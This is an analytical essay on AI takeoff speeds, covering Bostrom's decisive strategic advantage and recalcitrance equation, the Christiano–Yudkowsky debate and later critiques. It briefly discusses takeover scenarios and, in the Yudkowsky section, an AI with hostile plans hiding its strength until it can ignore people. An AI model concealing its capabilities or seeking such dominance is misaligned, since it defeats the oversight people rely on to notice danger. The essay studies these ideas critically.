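Bostrom deals with competition between projects in chapter 5, under a different term, "decisive strategic advantage". A project has this advantage if its technology and other strengths are enough for it to achieve "complete world domination" (p. 78). It could use this advantage to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI (p. 83).

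The speed of the takeoff affects this because an ordinary lead might be longer than the whole takeoff. Bostrom looks at the gaps between the rival superpowers in six military and space technologies (pp. 80–81). The Soviet Union had a fission bomb 49 months after the United States, the two countries first sent people into space a month apart, and the longest of the six gaps was 60 months. All six are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second began. In a slow one, several projects would be taking off at once. In a moderate one, either could happen.

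These were state programs that needed factories and launch sites, and in many cases spies helped the country that was behind. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison for AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind public-key encryption by the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978 (p. 82), so that gap was also a matter of years.

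He then gives an example to show that one project can win even if two takeoffs overlap (pp. 82–83). Each project needs nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human baseline | Still below the baseline |
| 6 | Three months short of the crossover | Human baseline |
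| 9 | Crossover | Six months short of the crossover |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months short of the crossover |
| 18 | Far beyond strong superintelligence, if growth continues | Strong superintelligence, unless the leader has stopped it |

At month 12, the leader is vastly more capable than all of humanity, while human engineers are still doing most of the work on the rival project. Bostrom concludes that the leader could disable the rival project and make its own lead permanent.

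In this example, the last three months matter more than the length of the whole takeoff. If the lead is longer than three months, the follower has not reached the crossover when the leader finishes. If the lead is one month, the follower is two months past the crossover but may still be well behind. If capability grows a thousandfold in those last three months at a steady exponential rate, the follower has a tenth of the leader's capability. If the same growth took twenty years, even a six-month lead would put the leader only about 19 per cent ahead. The gap therefore depends on how many times capability doubles during the lead, and Bostrom gives no figure for how large a gap is decisive.

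The example also assumes that the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's work, and that a project can improve its AI without much help from the rest of the world. Hanson had challenged these assumptions in 2008 by arguing that growth would be shared. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of the book, Brundage quotes a later version of Hanson's objection, that intelligence consists of many good mental modules and that "there's no one place to improve it". Brundage thought the book hardly settles the issue.

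Still, Bostrom was right to make this a separate question, as Sandberg had in 2009. With Bostrom's terms, one can call a takeoff fast or moderate without implying whether anybody wins.

### How long did experts expect it to take?

While Bostrom was working on the book, he and Vincent Müller, a philosopher also at FHI, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers. Müller and Bostrom avoided established terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which they thought would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would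 exist some day, then estimate the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
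| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The second group supplied 42 per cent of the replies and did much to raise the overall figure to 75 per cent. Its members had attended meetings on general AI in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organized. In the other groups, the typical respondent put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at only 50 per cent or slightly higher. Fewer than a third of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

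Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts give a low probability to a "fast takeoff", but a two-year takeoff is moderate by the book's standards. The survey's end point is also much lower than strong superintelligence, since a machine could outdo every individual human in most professions without outdoing all humans together. The median respondent's 10 per cent is therefore, if anything, higher than the probability they would have given to a takeoff lasting hours or days. Bostrom does not claim the respondents' support for his view of takeoff, and tells his readers that he thinks superintelligence is likelier to follow soon after human-level AI than they did (p. 20).

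### Christiano's doubling times

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher whom Bostrom thanks in the book's acknowledgments, later gave "fast" and "slow" different meanings. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) used "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and contrasted it with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. "Fast" thus took on the abruptness and the single project that people had associated with "hard".

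Christiano measured the difference by world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because output normally also doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent.

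A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can still be the kind of runaway growth that people usually call an intelligence explosion. If output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite eight years after the first of these doublings began.

His definition and Bostrom's can also classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose that AIs still below the human baseline double world output between 2040 and 2044, and that one of them then goes from the baseline to strong superintelligence in a week. The takeoff is slow for Christiano but fast for Bostrom, who measures only from the baseline. Now suppose that the first human-level AI is too expensive for most uses and takes three years to become strongly superintelligent, after which output suddenly doubles in one year. This takeoff is fast for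 Christiano and moderate for Bostrom.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AI first, and thought it would change the world almost as much as the better one. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

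### Why Yudkowsky disagreed

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in late 2021. Yudkowsky objected, among other things, to using world output as the measure. Regulators can keep a useful AI off the market for years, and he has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI with hostile plans would also have a reason to seem weaker than it was. Output might then grow at its usual pace until the AI was strong enough to ignore people. This is a good objection whatever one thinks about speed, because the measure could fail to give any warning when people most needed one. Such a takeoff would still count as fast under Christiano's definition, but perhaps only when it was too late to matter.

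Yudkowsky also rejected the forecast. He thought many inventions have no useful "slightly worse" version. For example, an atomic bomb whose design is not quite right does not work as a smaller atomic bomb. His main example was again the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. If AI followed the same course, chimpanzee-level AI, which could hardly double the world's output, would come only about a year before human-level AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calls this comparison very forced.

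Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a few small changes could produce a huge improvement. AI companies, on the other hand, want useful products and will make any easy change that improves them. The blog post compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before setting up a sales department. This reply considerably weakens the chimpanzee example, but it does not show that AI will improve smoothly, because companies can only make the easy changes they know about.

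They disagreed about recursive self-improvement in much the same way. Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the reactor again, where a tiny increase in k was enough to start runaway growth. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on how long the mediocre stage lasts. The economy has time to change first if that stage lasts five years, but not if it lasts five days. Neither the reactor nor the history of other inventions is enough to determine how long it will last.

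The practical disagreement is close to the one Bostrom's table of classes implies. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should try to solve the technical problem of controlling AI in advance, while someone who expects a slow one has more reason to work on how governments and companies will respond.

### What "takeoff speed" means now

Christiano's usage spread and confused people. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* was written by someone who had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano meant a smooth takeoff, which could bring superintelligence sooner because useful AIs would be speeding up AI research all along. Yudkowsky had objected to a similar claim in 2021, pointing out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. The blog post recommends "smooth"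 and "sharp" instead, but also accepts "soft" and "hard" because of their longer history.

The researcher Tom Davidson measures speed by what AI could do in the economy. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes his prediction that AIs will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Yudkowsky's point about self-driving cars does not apply to this measure, because it counts the jobs an AI is able to do, whether or not regulators allow it to. The measure also starts well below the human level, which the Institute's definition allows but Bostrom's does not.

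No single sense has replaced the others, so a writer in 2025 or 2026 who predicts a "fast takeoff" without defining it could mean a short time, a sudden jump or a jump in economic growth. In its online textbook on AI safety, the French research center CeSIA distinguishes speed from continuity, which is whether capabilities improve smoothly or in unexpected jumps. It notes that even a fast takeoff could be continuous. In his 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Ord examines the shape of the growth curve, which is distinct from both speed and continuity.

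## What do "optimization power" and "recalcitrance" mean, and what does the equation show?

Bostrom bases his case for a fast or moderate takeoff on two quantities, optimization power and recalcitrance. A machine's intelligence rises quickly if a lot of optimization power goes into improving it and its recalcitrance is low. "Recalcitrance" was his own term, but Yudkowsky had already given "optimization power" a different meaning in 2008.

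### Bits and effort

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post of October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how well an optimizer gets what it prefers. His method is to count the outcomes the optimizer would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, then divide by the number of possible outcomes. An optimizer that reaches one of the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes exerts 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If the target set is half as large, it exerts 11 bits. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because good outcomes can be extremely improbable. A trillion random shuffles of the letters in a book correspond to only 40 bits, and would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

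The number of bits depends on how one lists the outcomes. A chess program that wins scores 1.6 bits if the only outcomes are win, draw and loss, because it has reached the best of three, but it scores far more if every possible sequence of moves counts as an outcome. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* also objected that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky promised to address this in his next post, on efficient optimization across many fields, and added that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in any one field.

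In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as optimization power divided by resources. They started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Dividing by resources means that someone who achieves a goal by spending a lot of money counts as less intelligent than someone who achieves the same goal by spending little.

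No measure of optimization power won general acceptance. *How to measure optimisation power*, another blog post, asked whether there was a fully defined and agreed measure. One reader answered that Yudkowsky's was of little practical use and preferred a test that Legg had devised. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's measure already takes into account resources such as computing time and memory, since an AI that wastes them achieves less. That is true only where the waste affects the outcome, which is presumably why Muehlhauser and Salamon divided by resources.

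Bostrom defines optimization power as "quality-weighted design effort" (p. 65), meaning the work that goes into improving a system. Yudkowsky uses the term for a measure of the result, in bits. If a programmer tries 1,024 random changes to a program and keeps the best, the result measures about 10 bits. With 2,048 changes, it measures about 11. Doubling the work adds only a tenth more bits, so putting Yudkowsky's bits into Bostrom's equation doesn't give a sensible answer.

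Bostrom does not mention the change, and his bibliography does not list the 2008 post. The two formulas also look alike, since both divide optimization power by another quantity. Muehlhauser and Salamon divide it by resources to get intelligence, while Bostrom divides it by recalcitrance to get the rate at which intelligence increases. A reader who comes to the book from the Singularity Institute's papers could easily confuse them.

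### An equation that cannot be false

Bostrom starts from the idea that a system's intelligence increases faster the more design effort it receives and the better it responds to that effort. Recalcitrance is the inverse of this responsiveness. With I for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, he writes:

dI/dt = O/R

He calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its three terms. He does explain that one could calculate recalcitrance by comparing the design effort put into a system with the improvement it produces. For example, if ten engineers raise an AI's test score by five points in a year, recalcitrance is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If it takes twenty engineers to gain another five points the next year, recalcitrance has risen to 4.

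If recalcitrance is calculated this way, the equation always holds, because R is whatever value makes it hold. Physicists similarly define electrical resistance as voltage divided by current. Ohm discovered that for many materials this ratio stays the same when the voltage changes. The equation for intelligence gives no comparable rule for how recalcitrance changes as a system improves.

The equation also needs a scale for intelligence. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014. Under her post on the chapter (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 6*), a reader asked how to compare a computer with a faster one. The faster computer might count as twice as intelligent because it can calculate twice as many square roots, or as more intelligent only by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

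The choice of scale affects recalcitrance. If an AI's intelligence grows exponentially on the square-root scale, and the effort going into it grows at the same rate, recalcitrance is constant on that scale. If each doubling adds the same number of days to the weather forecast, intelligence grows only linearly on the weather scale. Effort still grows exponentially, so recalcitrance on the weather scale does too. Whether recalcitrance is constant therefore depends on the scale. A prediction that intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date depends less on the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite.

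Another member of the group made a related objection from the theory of computation. The fastest known methods for problems such as optimal scheduling take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so an exponential rise in computing power brings only a steady rise in the size of problem a computer can solve. An AI might then improve its hardware and software enormously without gaining a comparable advantage in managing an economy. The same member conceded that general-purpose programs for such problems had recently worked well in practice, since people rarely need the perfect solution.

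### Who supplies the effort

Bostrom divides optimization power into three parts (p. 75):

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The system's part is the work the AI does on itself, and the project's part is the work of its programmers and engineers. The world's part includes only outside work that improves this AI, such as advances in computer science or better chips. A project in complete isolation gets none of this help, even though its computers, ideas and staff's education all came from outside (p. 274).

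Most projects have only a small share of the world's relevant talent. The Manhattan Project was an exception because it brought so many of the best physicists to Los Alamos. An ordinary project may still do more to improve its own AI than the rest of the world does, since most outsiders are working on something else.

Bostrom expects total effort to increase during the takeoff, with people supplying the first increase. When an AI passes the human baseline, its project can raise money, hire researchers and buy computers. Outsiders will also take an interest, though some will work for competitors. He expects the change to be most dramatic if the AI takes the world by surprise. Later the AI may do more than everybody else combined, which marks the crossover. From then on, each gain in ability proportionally increases the effort going into the next gain.

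Grace tries to imagine how Google could reach the crossover. If Google made web searches 10 per cent faster, its own staff would benefit. They might spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, so the improvement would save them 0.05 per cent of that time, and they would make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google also drove its employees' cars and organized their meals and their thoughts, and improved all these services by 10 per cent at once, its employees might become almost 10 per cent more productive, and Google would have reached the crossover. The example shows that how close a project is to the crossover depends on how much of the project's work its own product can do, so even a large and profitable project can be far from it.

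A member of the reading group pointed out that the crossover, unlike Bostrom's fixed baselines, can move as the outside world improves its methods and tools. An AI could therefore reach strong superintelligence while outsiders were still doing most of the work to improve it. Bostrom's definitions permit this, because he says only that a system "may" pass the crossover during the takeoff. Grace adds that if AIs improve rapidly across the economy, outside effort will grow rapidly too.

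### Why recalcitrance might fall

Even with increasing effort, intelligence will rise slowly if each improvement is much harder than the last. Bostrom compares the problem to a jigsaw puzzle (p. 66). The corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them.

He finds recalcitrance fairly high for routes to superintelligence that don't use machines. Better nutrition helps malnourished people but does little for the well fed. Progress with drugs and genetic selection might become easier before it becomes harder, but children conceived through genetic selection still take years to grow up. A vast amount of effort goes into improving organizations, and this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year.

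Bostrom thinks recalcitrance may drop suddenly for brain emulation. The first emulation might need hundreds of scanning machines and a lot of new image processing. Improving it afterwards would mostly involve changing software, such as adding neurons to one region and seeing what happens. He expects recalcitrance to rise again once programmers have removed the obvious inefficiencies and tried the most promising changes. It could also rise for political reasons, if emulations or their supporters win a minimum wage or limits on copying.

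One can improve an AI's algorithms, content or hardware. The algorithms are the hardest to judge. The AI mentioned earlier jumps far above human level without stopping because somebody finds a single missing insight. Bostrom describes another AI with two subsystems, one for special problems and one for general reasoning. It always uses whichever subsystem's answer is better. If the special subsystem scores 50, and the general one starts at 10 and gains 10 a month, the AI's score stays at 50 for four months and then climbs by 10 a month, although the programmers work equally hard throughout. An observer who saw only the AI's score would think recalcitrance had collapsed.

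Bostrom's other reason comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter (p. 326), which he quotes on p. 70. Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale that includes every possible mind, though people treat them as the two ends of the scale of intelligence. An AI could therefore rise steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee while people still called it stupid. Then, in a month or so, it "crosses the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein". Bostrom's diagram of this scale shows the idiot and Einstein side by side, and he says in the caption that building a machine as clever as the idiot will almost certainly be harder than improving that machine until it is much cleverer than any human.

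The passage is a good warning about appearances, but it gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. If an AI climbs steadily from the mouse to the village idiot in fifty years and passes Einstein a month later, the gap between the idiot and Einstein is one six-hundredth of the gap between the mouse and the idiot. At the same pace, the AI will need another fifty years to rise as far above the idiot as the idiot is above the mouse. Strong superintelligence lies far above all of humanity combined, so the AI could pass through the human range in a month and still take several decades to become strongly superintelligent. A fast takeoff also requires the climb to speed up.

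Grace makes a similar criticism of this whole part of the chapter. She thinks the examples of the two subsystems and the village idiot show only how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. The example of the missing insight does involve low recalcitrance, but she argues that such large breakthroughs seem rare and that one could tell the same story about any technology.

### Are there overhangs?

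Bostrom relies more on content and hardware, where he thinks an AI might find an overhang it could exploit. By content he means what an AI knows, as opposed to how it thinks. His example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages without really understanding them. He imagines a distant descendant that reads as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old. It thinks faster than an adult but knows less, so it might be about as capable as an adult overall. Within a few weeks it has read and mastered the Library of Congress, and is at least weakly superintelligent.

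A project can expand its hardware by buying more computers. Bostrom estimates that a program running on one personal computer could have thousands of times as much computing power for a million dollars (p. 72), though a program that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. If many companies ran digital minds, they would bid up the price of computers until running an extra copy cost about as much as it earned. After that, growth would depend on new factories and better chips. Chips customized for the AI might add another factor of ten or a hundred.

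He thinks an overhang of algorithms is less likely, but in an endnote (p. 274) he suggests that neural networks might be an example. They required too much computing power to work well when researchers invented them, and began to win contests once graphics processors made them practical to run.

Grace doubts that much of this would be left by the time an AI reached human level. An AI that can read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet while learning to read. And if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the AI's builders would already have bought it. One reply is that the ability to use a resource might arrive suddenly, because an AI below some level cannot understand what it reads at all. The person who made this reply admitted that the sudden arrival would then need an explanation, and that the overhang cannot provide one. Another reply is that a human-level AI could earn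 or steal the money for more computers. The same person thought this would matter to a few people in a basement but not to a government project that already had plenty.

Grace is probably right about content. Companies train large language models on much of the text on the internet, so the models take in most of the available content while they are still improving. A hardware overhang is harder to dismiss, because a project may use a huge number of computers to train an AI and then need far fewer to run one copy of it, so the same machines can run many copies. This overhang would come from building the AI in the ordinary way, without anyone leaving a cheap resource unused.

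### The two scenarios in Box 4

In one of two examples in Box 4 (pp. 75–77), Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance is a constant k, that nobody outside helps, and that the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so that O = I. Then dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level of intelligence. The growth rate depends on k, and Bostrom suggests elsewhere in the chapter that in some scenarios the AI's intelligence might double within seconds.

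His other example makes recalcitrance fall. People outside supply a constant effort c, and the AI doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. A constant effort that produces exponential growth means that improvements keep getting easier, so Bostrom sets R = 1/I and gets dI/dt = cI. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals c. From then on it counts too, and the equation becomes:

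dI/dt = (c + I)I

Since the doubling time before the crossover was 18 months, c is 0.693/18, or about 0.0385 a month. Measuring from the crossover, the solution gives these dates:

| Capability compared with the crossover | Months after the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 |
| 8 times | 14.9 |
| 16 times | 16.4 |
| 1,000 times | 17.97 |
| Infinite | 18 |

Bostrom says that the AI has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but by his equation it has grown only about 260-fold by then. It reaches a thousandfold two days later, about nineteen hours before the equation makes it infinite.

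Bostrom makes a more confusing slip at the end of the example, where he says that "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant" would fail as the AI neared the physical limits of computing. But recalcitrance in this example halves each time the AI's intelligence doubles, and the infinite result depends on that. He must mean that recalcitrance could not keep falling.

Suppose the AI reached the crossover growing at the same speed and with the same constant outside help, but recalcitrance then stayed at its crossover value rather than falling. The next doubling would take 10.5 months instead of 7.5, and the thousandfold gain would take about thirteen and a half years instead of a year and a half. An observer who had seen only the first doubling would have had little chance of telling the two cases apart.

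Bostrom's reason for making recalcitrance fall is also weaker than it looks. In an endnote (p. 274), he concedes that Moore's law did not result from constant effort, since the chip industry kept building more factories and hiring more people. If that effort had doubled every 18 months along with the chips, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance. He suggests that an 18-month doubling per unit of effort may be plausible if one includes software improvements, but he gives no figures.

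### Which recalcitrance curves explode?

Bostrom writes that after the crossover, the feedback leads to "explosive growth" under "a fairly wide range of different shapes of the recalcitrance curve" (p. 76). His two examples are not enough to test that claim, but both are cases of a simple general formula.

Let the AI do all the work, so that O = I. This also settles the problem of scale, because it measures the AI's intelligence by the amount of design work it can do. Now let R = kI^m, where m measures how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. If m is 1, recalcitrance doubles when intelligence doubles, and if m is −1 it halves. Substituting both into Bostrom's equation gives:

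dI/dt = I/(kI^m) = I^(1−m)/k

This is the family of equations used above to test the fizzle-or-explode argument, with 1 − m as the exponent. If m is 0, it is Bostrom's constant case. For any other value, and starting from I = 1, the solution is:

I = (1 + mt/k)^(1/m)

When m is negative, I becomes infinite at t = k/|m|, where |m| is the size of m without its sign. When m is positive, I rises as a power of time, which is always slower than an exponential in the end. With k set at one year, the results are:

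| m | Recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | Growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves | Infinite after 1 year | Just under 1 year |
| −0.1 | Falls 7% | Infinite after 10 years | 5 years |
| 0 | Stays the same | Exponential | 7 years |
| 0.1 | Rises 7% | Tenth power of time | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Rises 41% | Square of time | 61 years |
| 1 | Doubles | Straight line | 999 years |
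| 2 | Quadruples | Square root of time | 500,000 years |

If "explosive" means that intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date, Bostrom's claim holds only when recalcitrance falls. If exponential growth also counts, it holds when recalcitrance is constant too, but not when it keeps rising. That covers a wide range of recalcitrance curves, but excludes those in which improvements keep getting harder to find, as one would expect if researchers make the easy ones first.

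The table fits better with Bostrom's more cautious statement on p. 74 that a fast or moderate takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance is constant or rises slightly. With a slight rise (m = 0.1), growth is ultimately slower than exponential, but the thousandfold gain takes only three years longer than with constant recalcitrance (m = 0). If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, however, the gain takes a thousand years instead of seven.

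As with Yudkowsky's equations, the shape of the curve doesn't determine the timescale, since all these times are multiples of k. If k is one day, an AI with m at 0.5 grows a thousandfold in two months, and even linear growth gets there in under three years. Growth can therefore be far from explosive in the mathematical sense and still be much too fast for governments to deal with. Bostrom ends Box 4 by claiming that the feedback tends to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. This is true, because an AI that helps with the work adds to the total effort, but the takeoff could be shorter by a week or by a century.

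### Yudkowsky's versions

For an example similar to his constant case, Bostrom cites "Yudkowsky (2008b)" (p. 274), which his bibliography identifies as *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky asks what would happen to Moore's law if the engineers at Intel, the chip maker, had to use computers from 1998, or if somebody gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect engineers with the old computers to add transistors only as fast as in 1998. Most of the thinking happens in human brains, so Intel's products help its engineers only somewhat, and in Bostrom's terms the company is a long way from the crossover.

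The chip designers described earlier, who run on the chips they design, are past it. Their case is closer to Bostrom's falling recalcitrance than to constant recalcitrance, where he cites it. A fixed amount of human effort already makes chips improve exponentially, so R falls as 1/I, and m is −1. If the designers speed up continuously rather than at the end of each doubling, their chips become infinitely fast after 26 months. In Box 4, where human effort at the crossover matches the AI's own, it takes 18 months.

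In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tried to give Hanson a more general rule. A process that improves as y = e^t has a rate of improvement of e^t. When the process works on itself, y replaces t, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C. For y = t², he wrote dy/dt = y², which also becomes infinite but doesn't follow the same rule. The rate of improvement of t² is 2t, so replacing t with y gives dy/dt = 2y, which is ordinary exponential growth. The error is forgivable in a comment, but it shows that whether recursion explodes can depend on exactly how one writes the equation.

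Yudkowsky admitted in the same comment that recursion "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick". He wrote that the recursive version would be slower than the original if returns increased less than proportionally. This agrees with the table, where an AI with m above 0 eventually falls behind any exponential curve, including the steady growth that human engineers might have kept up without the AI.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which Bostrom cites after the village idiot passage as a more recent discussion. There he asks about the returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to develop better algorithms or computers. If an AI redesigns itself every year and each redesign lets it do 10 per cent more work, its capacity grows exponentially. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so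 on, its capacity never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. If they are 10, 20, then 40 per cent and so on, growth keeps accelerating, producing an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's question has one unknown, the return on reinvestment, while Bostrom's equation has two, the effort that goes in and how hard the system is to improve. The return is closer to something one can observe, because an outside observer sees only the resulting growth and would have to estimate the effort separately. But Bostrom's division has an advantage for the period before the crossover, when most of the effort comes from people, whose numbers and budgets an observer can count. Yudkowsky's question has no good answer for that period, since the AI is reinvesting very little.

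### What the argument needs

An equation that holds by definition cannot show that a takeoff will be fast, so Bostrom must get his conclusion from what he assumes about O and R. Grace set out these assumptions in 2014, including some that he does not state but seems to need. Her version of the argument has ten steps:

1. Growth in intelligence is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, which is "true by definition".
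2. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance will probably fall or stay the same.
3. Optimization power will increase after that.
4. The ratio between them will remain about as high until the crossover.
5. Either a high ratio will produce explosive growth before the crossover, or the crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster along with the AI's ability.
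8. Recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. The AI will therefore get from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. The whole rise from human level to superintelligence will therefore probably take minutes to years.

Grace did not think the argument succeeded, though she asked readers to tell her if she had been unfair to it. She considered step 5 the most controversial. Bostrom gives good reasons to expect more people and money to go into a promising AI, but many projects attract more of both without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. She wanted to know how large the increase would be and how far away the crossover was, but the chapter gives neither figure.

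She also questioned how much extra effort achieves. She chose renewable energy as a test before looking at the results. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but several measures of technical progress continued in nearly straight lines. By Bostrom's definition, recalcitrance must have risen as funding increased. The example shows that an increase in O may not produce a proportional increase in speed, though one technology is a small sample and research can take years to produce results.

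The best reply to Grace uses her own Google example. Faster searches hardly help Google because searching is a tiny part of its employees' work. An AI project mostly needs people who can think about AI, and a human-level AI would provide that thinking. If 5,000 people in the world can contribute usefully to a certain AI, its project has passed the crossover once it can run 10,000 copies of the AI that are as good as those people, even on a small budget. Few other products can replace most of the labor that goes into making them, so the failure of ordinary projects to outgrow the world is weak evidence about an AI project.

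The reply depends on the copies being good enough. Bostrom's takeoff starts when the AI equals a representative adult, and ten thousand representative adults would not add much to AI research. The AI must first become a competent researcher, while humans still do most of the work of improving it. This might not take long if Yudkowsky is right that the range of human intelligence is narrow. A competitor's copies also count towards O(world) only if their discoveries reach the project, which helps the project. If discoveries spread easily, as Hanson expected, outside effort would grow with everybody's AIs and the crossover would move further away. The old objection that fast minds must wait for slower processes still applies after the crossover, and Grace mentions a version of it by the writer Kevin Kelly.

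Step 8 has had less attention than step 5 but, judging by the general formula, seems to deserve more. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, as in Box 4, with k at one year and the AI doing all the work, the AI improves tenfold in about eleven months. If recalcitrance then rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, the AI improves at a constant rate and takes almost ten more years to reach a thousand times its starting intelligence. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise again for brain emulations after the easy improvements have been made. For AI, he says only that it might stay low for "some distance beyond" the crossover, perhaps until the AI approaches the physical limits of computing (p. 76), and he grants that nobody yet knows the shape of the curve well (p. 77).

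## Has recalcitrance been measured?

Bostrom gave recalcitrance no units and acknowledged that nobody knew the shape of its curve well. Nobody has measured it directly since, but several people have tried to work out how it changes as an AI improves, first from statistical theory and later from data on research.

### The limits of prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, narrowed the question from intelligence in general to prediction. An AI needs to predict well to break into computers, manipulate people or improve itself. If prediction is very hard to improve, Benthall argued, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion on its own. Prediction is also easier to analyze than intelligence, because statistics describes exactly how an ideal predictor works.

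That account is Bayes' theorem. An agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by how probable the hypothesis makes the observed data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and an agent considers both equally likely. Three tosses then come up heads, which happens one time in eight with a fair coin and every time with a two-headed one. The agent's probability that the coin has two heads is now 8/9.

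Benthall listed four things that such an agent could improve and asked how far each improvement can go:

| What the agent improves | Limit | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | The exact answer | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior probabilities | The true prior | Always infinite |
| Data | None | Unknown |

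In the coin example, an agent that arrives at exactly 8/9 is as accurate as it can be. It can rewrite its code to get the answer sooner, up to the limit of its hardware. If it had started by giving the two-headed coin a probability of 1 in 1,000, its answer would have been less than 1 per cent. To learn which prior was better, it would have to toss the coin again, because more thinking wouldn't tell it. Benthall concludes that an AI trying to predict better would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

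Benthall's argument shows that progress through better algorithms must eventually end, but not that it will end soon. Exact Bayesian calculation takes far too long for most real problems, so programs use approximations that may be a long way from the limit. Benthall does not estimate how far, so recalcitrance could be low for most of the remaining distance even if it is infinite at the limit.

Benthall leaves the recalcitrance of data and hardware open, because it depends on the AI's surroundings. If an AI has to search harder for useful data and better chips as it improves, recalcitrance will rise with its intelligence. But Bostrom relied mainly on data and hardware that already exist, such as the books in the Library of Congress that the AI has not yet read, and an AI would not have to search for those. Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive, although he presents it in his subtitle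 as a refutation of Bostrom's.

He also worked out what rising recalcitrance does to Bostrom's equation. The AI and its human helpers together supply an effort of aI + b, and recalcitrance rises in a straight line as cI + d:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

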